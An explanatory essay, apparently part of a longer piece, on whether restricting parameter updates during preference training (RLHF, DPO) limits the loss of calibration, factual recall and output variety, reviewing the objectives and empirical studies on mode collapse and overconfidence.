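# Does constraining the update subspace preserve calibration and knowledge during preference training?

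## What is preference training, and what is a restricted update?

Preference training adjusts a language model according to judgements of which of two answers is better. It does much to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions politely and to the point. Researchers have also linked it to side effects. The trained model may be more confident in its answers than its accuracy warrants, give nearly the same answer every time, or do worse on tests of factual knowledge. One proposed remedy is to restrict how training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Whether this can help depends on what causes the side effects.

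### From predicting text to preferred answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The model acquires most of its knowledge about the world at this stage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then goes on to Florida's governor, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar, much as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has been through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both outputs contain the fact, but the text around it differs. So when a test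 score falls after training, researchers have to determine whether the model lost a fact or only changed how it answers.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The model learns to imitate example answers token by token and picks up the question-and-answer format. Preference training follows. It compares whole answers, so the model gets information about what to avoid as well as what to produce. Lambert credits SFT mainly with format and preference training mainly with style. Many developers now add a separate stage of reinforcement learning, with its own source of reward, on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

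In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models whose training recipe much later work follows. They hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the comparisons and 31,000 for the final reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

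### The RLHF and DPO objectives

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use people's comparisons of answers to train a second network, the reward model, which assigns a score $r(x,y)$ to each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which people choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If the two rewards are equal, this probability is 50%, and if the reward for $y_1$ is one point higher, it is 73%.

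The language model then trains to score well without moving too far. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$. The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and answers that the model in training produces. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi_\theta$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$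 over the trained model's answers, and it is zero if the two distributions are the same. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the starting model gives each a 50% probability, and the reward model scores one a point higher than the other. Shifting the probabilities to 90% and 10% raises the average reward by 0.4 and produces a divergence of about 0.37. At $\beta=1$, the gain in reward only slightly exceeds the penalty. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is under 0.04, and shifting further would increase the reward minus the penalty.

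Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model would settle on a few high-scoring answers. Korbak and Perez (2022) make the second point more strongly in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, arguing that maximizing reward alone unavoidably collapses the model into a degenerate distribution. With the penalty, training approximates a Bayesian update in which the starting model is the prior and the reward supplies the evidence.

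Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective with no separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the distribution that maximizes the RLHF objective, which has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The ideal model takes each starting probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward (a small $\beta$ makes that factor steep, which is why the objective tends to sharpen output). $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. But one can solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$, and in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt the $Z$ terms cancel. Now put the language model itself in place of $\pi_r$, and write $\rho(y)$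 for the log ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of an answer $y$. The result is the DPO loss, which training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$, the rejected one is $y_l$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is now a set of prompts with such pairs. Each $\rho$ measures how much likelier an answer has become since training began. Both values of $\rho$ start at zero, and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so the initial loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two values of $\rho$. The loss approaches zero as the gap grows but never reaches it, so widening the gap on any single pair always lowers that pair's loss further.

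RLHF samples new answers from the model throughout training, while standard DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). DPO also needs only two models in memory, compared with four for classic RLHF.

### Calibration, factual recall and variety

The alignment tax is the loss of general ability that accompanies preference or safety training. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) used the word "tax" for the concern that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. In its coding tests, a prompt designed to elicit helpful, honest and harmless behaviour made small models worse and the two largest ones better. Ouyang and colleagues later observed the tax in their RLHF-trained models, which did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on a test of choosing sensible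 continuations (HellaSwag), and in translating French into English.

The measured size of the tax depends on the baseline. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract the finished model's score from the pretrained model's score. Xiao and colleagues describe the tax as a drop relative to the SFT model. The first definition also counts any losses caused by SFT, so comparing a pretrained model with a finished chatbot cannot by itself show that preference training caused a drop.

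Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be right. For a language model, the confidence may be the probability it computes for an answer or a figure it states in words, and the two can differ.

The standard summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

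$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

$M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of answers. For example, a model might give 60 of 100 answers at 90% confidence, with 70% of those right, and the other 40 at 60% confidence, with 55% of those right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05, so the ECE is $0.6\times0.20+0.4\times0.05=0.14$.

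Both gaps in this example come from overconfidence, but the formula takes absolute values, so an equally underconfident model would also get 0.14. A model with a low ECE can still be uninformative. The model above gets 64 out of 100 answers right. If it gave all 100 answers 64% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but the confidence scores wouldn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

Factual recall is a model's ability, using only its weights, to produce facts it learned in pretraining. Testers ask questions without supplying text that contains the answers, and count the correct replies. The count falls if the model has lost a fact, but also if it declines to answer or hedges.

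Variety is how much a model's answers differ when it is sampled many times on the same prompt. Computed confidence comes from the same probabilities that the answers are sampled from, so variety and calibration can both deteriorate while knowledge stays intact. Suppose that on a certain kind of question the model splits 60 to 40 between two answers, and the more likely answer is right 60% of the time. Training then moves the split to 95 to 5 without changing which answer is more likely. Accuracy stays at 60%, but the answers now hardly vary and confidence exceeds accuracy by 35 points.

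### Restricting the update

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices. A layer takes a list of numbers $a$, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$, and outputs $h=Wa$. Fine-tuning replaces $W$ with $W+\Delta W$. If $W$ has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, full fine-tuning can adjust each of the 16,777,216 entries of $\Delta W$ independently. A restricted update confines $\Delta W$ to a chosen subspace, meaning a limited set of directions.

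Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), freezes $W$ and writes the change as a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W=BA$. For the matrix above, $B$ is $4096\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times 4096$, where $r$ is the rank. Only $A$ and $B$ are trained, and $B$ starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged. The number of trainable values is the rank times the sum of $W$'s two dimensions (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). At rank 8, that is $8\times(4096+4096)=65{,}536$, or one for every 256 values in the full matrix.

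$A$ measures the input's components along eight directions, and $B$ uses them to form a combination of eight output directions. If an input has no component along $A$'s eight directions, the update leaves the layer's output unchanged. But training picks those directions, and nothing steers it away from directions that other skills use. The rank also doesn't limit how large the change may be.

This is unsurprising because LoRA was designed to save memory and storage. With GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and quality on their benchmarks matched or beat full fine-tuning. They reasoned that the change a task requires has a low "intrinsic rank", and found that a rank of one or two can suffice in a model where the full rank is 12,288. If the same is true of preferences, a rank limit should reduce learning only slightly. It may then also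 allow most of the effects of a full update, including the harmful ones.

Gradient projection prevents updates along protected directions and leaves the others free. An ordinary training step moves the weights opposite to the gradient, the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest. Gradient projection first subtracts the part of the gradient that lies along the protected directions. If the gradient is $(3,4)$ and the protected direction is the first axis, the step uses $(0,4)$. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, proved that the remaining gradient still lowers the loss on the new task, provided the step is small enough and the projection has not removed the whole gradient. They protect the directions in which the network's outputs on old examples change fastest. A step at right angles to these directions leaves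 those outputs almost unchanged, but only near the current weights, so the protection fails at large learning rates.

Other methods use projection to preserve a layer's outputs on the inputs it receives during old tasks. If those inputs span 100 of the 4096 possible directions, requiring $\Delta W$ to map them all to zero keeps those outputs exactly the same. This is called an update in the null space, and it still leaves $3996\times4096$, or about 16.4 million, numbers free. Projection can thus protect specific outputs while keeping nearly 98% of the layer's freedom to learn, whereas LoRA at rank 8 removes more than 99% of that freedom without protecting anything in particular. However, projection requires knowing which inputs to protect.

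### Retaining and learning

Projection comes from continual learning, the study of how a model can keep acquiring knowledge while retaining what it has (*Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, 2026). The field's persistent problem is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp fall in performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones. The standard terms for the two conflicting goals are stability, the ability to retain performance on old tasks, and plasticity, the ability to learn from new data (*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, 2026). Keeping a model's weights fixed, for example, preserves its performance on old tasks but prevents it from learning.

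Farajtabar and colleagues compared ordinary training with projection in a small network that learned to read handwritten digits under five different shufflings of the pixels, one after another. By the end, accuracy on the first shuffling had dropped to 60.6% with ordinary training. It was 79.5% with projection, compared with 93.2% for a network that trained on all the data together. Both methods reached 92.4% on the last shuffling, so projection did not reduce new learning here.

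That result is about as favorable as one could hope for. But Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, warn that each protected task leaves a smaller subspace for the next, and that the strict form of projection works poorly or fails when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially. Such overlap seems normal for language models, since preference data and factual questions are both ordinary prose.

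Sun and colleagues treat SFT followed by preference training as continual learning, with two complications. Between stages, the data changes and the objective shifts from imitating text to ranking answers. The model must also retain a general ability that is broad and ill-defined, so a few small reference datasets have to serve as a proxy for it.

### Interference, and losses the objective asks for

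Interference is damage done when an update for one goal disturbs weights that serve another. The damage is avoidable, because some other setting of the weights would have pleased the raters just as well and preserved the old skill. Farajtabar and colleagues describe a telltale sign of interference, that networks forget earlier tasks even though they have the capacity to solve old and new ones when trained on both at once. Sun and colleagues attribute only part of the alignment tax to interference, and list other possible causes, including the choice of data, a badly specified objective and poorly judged refusals.

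Even an optimizer that reached the RLHF optimum exactly on the training prompts and changed no other behaviour would cause some losses. The answer probabilities would still follow the formula for $\pi_r$, and with a small $\beta$ they would usually be more concentrated than the starting model's. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that under common settings, such as weak regularization, the target distribution is itself concentrated. If so, successful training would itself make the model collapse onto a few answers.

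Guo and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers, which were not trained on preferences. Late in training, one network's error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its predicted probabilities became less accurate. The network was learning a single task, so the update had no earlier skill to interfere with.

Restricting the update could be expected to reduce interference, but it may do little about sharpening caused by the objective itself. Hess and colleagues stress that gradient projection changes only the route training takes, not the loss function or its minima. The route can still affect performance. When they trained a network on all its old and new data together, accuracy on the first task still dropped severely each time a new task arrived. They tried to make use of this effect by combining projection with replay of old data, but found no clear and consistent benefit.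 If every good minimum has sharp output, though, every route to one ends in sharp output. LoRA also leaves the loss function unchanged, but it limits which minima training can reach. This limit can reduce the sharpening caused by the objective only by also reducing some of the preference learning, which raising $\beta$ or stopping early would do more simply. A restricted model that keeps its variety is therefore interesting only if it has learned the preferences about as well as an unrestricted one.

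Either interference or the objective can cause a model to lose facts, calibration or variety. The RLHF penalty and the DPO loss both apply only to the prompts in the training set. If the model also becomes overconfident about chemistry questions that no rater saw, the objective did not require that, and a restriction might prevent it. Ouyang and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ never fully restored their scores on SQuAD and DROP, even when it greatly reduced the reward, as we would expect if some of the damage was on prompts that the penalty does not cover. The objective can also cause lost facts. If raters prefer a reply that hedges to one that commits to a date, the model learns to hedge, and the test counts the date as missing. No choice of protected directions will restore that date without also undoing something the raters wanted.

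## How much variety does preference training remove, and why?

The training objective explains lost variety more simply than it explains the other two side effects. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, first by SFT and then by RLHF. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from both models and scored their variety. One score counts distinct word sequences. Another averages the distances between the summaries' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate network produces to represent meaning. The RLHF model's summaries were much less varied on both scores. A third score, based on how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference between the models.

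Kirk and colleagues also saw no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF models that follow general instructions. They suspected their measures were the reason, because these suit outputs of about a sentence and are sensitive to length, and RLHF models tend to write longer answers. Their evidence for a large loss therefore came from one task, although a second family of models showed the same pattern on that task.

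### Where along the pipeline variety falls

In a much broader later study, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used Olmo 3, a model family whose developers published a checkpoint after every stage of training. They compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each on 15 tasks, including summarization, mathematics, code, fiction and contested questions of value. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt. To scores like Kirk's they added the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different outputs the 16 contain. It is 1 if all 16 are the same and 16 if they have nothing in common.

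The checkpoints belong to three lineages that start from the same base model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which they learned in SFT from about 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models. Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT data came from more varied sources. Both lineages then went through DPO on 200,000 to 260,000 answer pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on checkable problems. RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO. The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

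| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | −7 | 93% |

Only the DPO column measures preference training, because the last stage rewards correct answers and has no KL penalty. DPO removed about a tenth of the variety that SFT had left in Think, and more than a third of what it had left in Instruct. This was only about a sixteenth of the total loss in Think and a third in Instruct. DPO removed much more on some tasks. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the base model scored 0.279 for variety, and Instruct scored 0.223 after SFT and 0.075 after DPO.

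Karouzos and colleagues attribute the large SFT loss in Think to its data, since two related teachers produce similar answers. This is plausible, but the gap between Think's 62% loss and Instruct's 38% doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost 62%, and recovered some of that variety. The gap therefore reflects both the breadth of the data and the effects of retraining a narrow model. The small DPO loss in Think is easier to explain, because little variety remained to remove. Both lineages end up with about 1.8 really different outputs out of 16, compared with 3.4 for the base model.

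The models lost more variety in meaning than in wording. On story prompts, variety in wording, measured by distinct word sequences, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while variety in meaning, measured by embedding distance, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Some of the lost variety also came from bad outputs. The base model gets only 56% of a set of grade-school math problems right, and wrong answers can differ in many ways. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again among correct outputs alone. 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following formatting instructions, 57% to 64% on the math tests, and less than 10% on HumanEval, a programming test. Stories have no correct answer, but a language model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

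The remaining loss of variety makes repeated sampling less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers to the grade-school problems raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think gives almost the same answer every time. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model less accurate.

Karouzos and colleagues also switched off the written reasoning in the Think models to test whether that format was limiting the variety of answers. They conclude that variety did not recover and that the collapse is in the weights. Their summarization results don't fit this well. On Reddit posts, the finished model's embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 without the reasoning. Summary quality also fell steeply, so part of the increase may be noise, but I would not rule out the format as a cause for this task.

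### Too much variety

The base model's variety, which is the baseline in these comparisons, is not necessarily the right amount. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with people. They estimated how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. The model is less varied than people if this ratio is above 1 and more varied if it is below 1.

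The study began with four instruction-tuned models, two from the Qwen family and two from the Gemma family. On opinion surveys, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where variety was measured by the structural similarity of programs rather than exact matches, both Gemma models were less varied than human programmers and both Qwen models were more varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. So a fine-tuned model can be more or less varied than people, and whether losing variety is harmful depends on how varied the model was to begin with and what the user wants it to match.

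Skobelev and colleagues then gave the models further SFT on human answers. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, all four models came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Smaller samples sometimes moved a model away from the human level. One Qwen model that started close to it rose to a ratio of 2.22 before recovering. On the programming problems, training moved the models toward the human level, whether they had started above or below it.

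Their theory explains why this should happen. Let $p$ be the human distribution of answers and $q$ the model's. The probability that two answers match differs between $p$ and $q$ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$. If the divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. SFT reduces this divergence, so with enough data from the right people, the model's variety must approach theirs. An SFT model is narrow if its examples are narrow or too few. Preference training aims at a different distribution, and more data does not make that distribution broader.

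### Why the objective sharpens output

Consider two answers to one prompt, and suppose that a share $p$ of people prefer the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that fits these people perfectly gives the first answer a reward that is higher by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The formula for the ideal RLHF or DPO model, $\pi_r$, then gives the ratio of its two probabilities as

$$\frac{\pi_r(y_1)}{\pi_r(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

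If two answers start out equally likely, the trained model's odds of giving the first are the odds that people prefer it, raised to the power $1/\beta$. If 70% of people prefer the first answer, those odds are 7 to 3. At $\beta=1$ the model gives that answer 70% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$ the odds become $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1, and the model gives it 99.98% of the time. With a 55% majority and the same $\beta$, the model gives the preferred answer 88% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result and notes that developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. A model that concentrates so much probability on one answer will also tend to be overconfident.

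The power applies only to people's preferences, not to the starting odds. If the starting model had favored the second answer by 9 to 1, the first would still end up with a probability of 99.8% at $\beta=0.1$. But if people are evenly divided, the two answers earn the same reward and the starting odds do not change. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* highlights that when a rare answer and a common one earn the same reward, lowering $\beta$ does not make the rare one more likely relative to the common one.

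Under the same formula, preference training can also increase variety. Suppose the model starts with a 90 to 10 split, 60% of people prefer the rarer answer, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Training then moves the split to about 54 to 46. A similar effect may explain why DPO slightly raised variety on a few of the math and code tasks in the Olmo study. Usually, though, the starting model already tends to favor the answers people like, so the net effect is sharpening, which reduces variety.

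Theorists give three explanations of the cause that seem to conflict but are all compatible with the formula. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing expected reward, which the penalty only counteracts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum leaves some probability on every answer the starting model could give. The pressure comes from the reward, as Korbak and Perez argued. The penalty keeps the probability of other answers above zero, but that probability can still be very small, and a user who samples 16 times will almost never see an answer with a probability of 0.02%.

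Kirk and colleagues tried several values of $\beta$ on summarization and found that a larger $\beta$, which means a stronger penalty, gave less varied and generally worse summaries. The formula implies the opposite effect on variety, because a larger $\beta$ should keep the model closer to its starting point. I take this as a sign that real training runs can lose variety on the way to the optimum for reasons the formula leaves out, so we shouldn't attribute every measured loss of variety to the objective.

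### What a restriction can and cannot change

The formula for the optimum doesn't include the model's weights, so a model that reaches the optimum is equally sharp on the training prompts regardless of which weights training changed. A restriction can keep more variety on those prompts only by preventing the model from reaching the optimum.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives a theoretical version of the same point in terms of distance from the starting model. The ideal model, which training aims to reach, can make an answer more likely by a factor on the order of $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is about 22,000 (which is possible only for answers that start out very rare). A restriction that kept every model much closer than this to the starting model would therefore exclude the ideal one.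 LoRA doesn't obviously do this, because it limits the rank of a change but not its size.

At least for DPO, though, a restriction might preserve some variety without giving up anything that people as a group prefer. The formula assumes that the model learns what share of people prefer each answer. If a dataset has only one judgement per pair, the observed share is 100%, and because the DPO loss never reaches zero, unlimited training could push the model well past the optimum. A restriction that made individual pairs harder to memorize might limit this. I doubt that it would preserve much variety at the usual settings, because the optimum itself is already so sharp.

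Preference training can make a model's output less varied even when the updates are restricted. Kirk and colleagues froze the first 80% of the layers in their summarization models, and Slocum and colleagues trained with LoRA throughout. Both still found a drop in variety. Neither group ran the same diversity comparison with full updates, so we can't tell from their results whether the restriction made the drop smaller.

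### Changing the objective instead

If the objective causes the sharpening, the direct remedy is to change the objective. Slocum and colleagues start from the fact that the KL penalty combines two quantities. Entropy, $H(\pi)$, measures how spread out the model's answers are. Cross-entropy, $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, measures how unlikely those answers are under the starting model. The divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, so a single number $\beta$ has to decide both how varied the model should be and how closely it should follow its starting point. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives each quantity its own coefficient:

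$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta$ is the same as ordinary RLHF. In general, the ideal model's odds are the starting odds raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$, times people's odds raised to the power $1/\alpha$. In the earlier example, with $\beta=0.1$ and equal starting odds, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the first answer's probability from 99.98% to 98.6%, and raising it to 1 lowers the probability to 70%.

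A large $\alpha$ also shrinks the differences in probability that the model learned before preference training. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, an answer that was a million times less likely than another becomes only about four times less likely, unless the reward model gives it a lower score. Many of those unlikely answers are nonsense. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined at high values of $\alpha$ and that intermediate values worked best. They also point out that some disagreement in preference data is noise. Raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in one dataset they used, and when the disagreement comes from error, strongly favoring the majority answer is useful.

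The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ works like a temperature, the setting that makes sampling more or less random. Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time, so small errors build up over a long answer. SPL acts on the probability of whole answers and keeps their ranking. Slocum and colleagues tested both on Mistral 7B models, pairing each of three quality measures with each of three variety measures. SPL offered a better tradeoff than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine pairs, and it beat every sampling method they tried on six. However, each value of $\alpha$ needs its own training run, while a user can change the ordinary temperature at any time.

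The drawback is clearer in mathematics. The next table gives the share of grade-school problems that each model solved in one attempt and in 128 attempts, with $\alpha/\beta=1.1$ for SPL.

| Problems | DPO, 1 attempt | SPL, 1 attempt | DPO, 128 attempts | SPL, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.2% | 24.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 9.0% | 5.8% | 85.3% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 1.4% | 1.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

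SPL helps on hard problems if the user can make many attempts and recognize a correct answer. It is worse for a user who wants one answer to an ordinary question. Raising DPO's sampling temperature to 1.1 provides part of the gain on hard problems without new training, solving 54.1% of them in 128 attempts. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p sampling, which discards tokens that are very unlikely compared with the most likely one, DPO did better on the hard grade-school problems and SPL did better on a harder set of competition problems.

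Other proposals change the reward rather than the penalty. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes raising the reward of good answers that the starting model rarely gives, by just enough that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. In the paper's tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, this increased variety without reducing quality. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead divides each reward by the model's current probability of reaching that outcome, so that the model produces outcomes in proportion to their reward. Both methods need a reward that reliably identifies good answers, which is easier to get for math problems than for matters of taste. In matters of taste, small errors in a reward model would determine which rare answers are promoted.

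## Does preference training make a model overconfident?

Preference training tends to make a model overconfident on the prompts that raters see, because its objective sharpens the choice between answers. But researchers usually test calibration on exam questions, which the preference data may not include. The evidence that overconfidence extends to those questions starts with two plots that OpenAI published in 2023.

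### The GPT-4 plots

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model's calibration before and after post-training, using part of MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. The researchers sorted the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A to D into bins and plotted how often the letters in each bin were correct. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

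On multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained and RLHF versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average. The exams and the MMLU questions are different tests, but the two results suggest that post-training changed how much probability GPT-4 put on its answers more than it changed which answers it favored.

OpenAI plotted calibration only before and after post-training, which included SFT as well as RLHF, so the plots can't show which of them harmed it. The final model's probabilities may also have been quite usable. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right, compared with 55% of similarly confident answers from GPT-3.5. These figures cover only very confident answers, but a three-point error there would trouble few users.

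### Four overconfident models

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from MMLU, medical entrance exams and elementary science. It measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all the options. The models' expected calibration errors (ECEs) ranged from 0.142 to 0.201. The worst-calibrated model, a DPO-trained Mistral, got 63% of the questions right, so if all its calibration error came from overconfidence, its average confidence was about 83%.

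Xiao and colleagues call poor calibration a universal issue in aligned models, but they chose these four models partly because they were badly calibrated. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had decent calibration in their tests, and they instead used Tulu, the Allen Institute for AI's version of the same model, which was a harder case for their repair. They don't specify whether they tested Meta's chat version, which has also been through preference training. If they did, preference training doesn't always cause serious overconfidence. Either way, the range of 0.142 to 0.201 describes bad cases and doesn't show how common they are.

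One of the four models, Vicuna 7B, may not have had any preference training. The paper lists it as an RLHF model, but the appendix describes it only as Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 user-shared conversations, which is SFT. Its ECE was 0.142, not far below the 0.156 of the best DPO model, so SFT alone may be enough to make a model overconfident.

The paper attributes the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a modest majority among raters becomes a near-certain choice by the model. Xiao and colleagues argue that this sharpening generalizes to pairs of answers outside the training data, and then to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. If they are right, overconfidence on exam questions is a side effect that the training objective does not require, and restricting the update might limit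 it. However, the experiments measured the overconfidence without testing whether it spread this way. They did not vary how sharply the models separated preferred from rejected answers and check whether exam confidence changed as a result.

For Tulu alone, the paper also plots ECE after pretraining, SFT, DPO and the repair. This is its only evidence that separates the effect of DPO from that of the earlier stages. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows the same Tulu models and counts confident errors, which rose from 258 after SFT to 621 after DPO. The entropy of the first token, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are when it starts its answer, fell from 2.82 to 2.15. The rise in confident errors doesn't by itself show that calibration got worse, because a model whose confidence rises on every answer also gives more confident answers that are right. But the fall in entropy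 shows that DPO sharpened Tulu's output beyond what SFT had done.

### Which stage does the damage?

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They trained LLaMA 7B themselves, measuring its ECE along the way on MMLU and two text-continuation tests. In one test the model continued ordinary text, and in the other it predicted the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage. In all three evaluations, confidence was the probability of the predicted token.

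Zhu and colleagues found that SFT made LLaMA's calibration worse. The effect was larger with Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples that a GPT model generated from 175 seed tasks, than with OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. Calibration got worse with almost every further pass over the data. On MMLU, one pass over OpenAssistant left the model better calibrated than the original LLaMA, but later passes undid the gain. They then applied RLHF to the model trained on Alpaca for three passes and saw no significant change in ECE.

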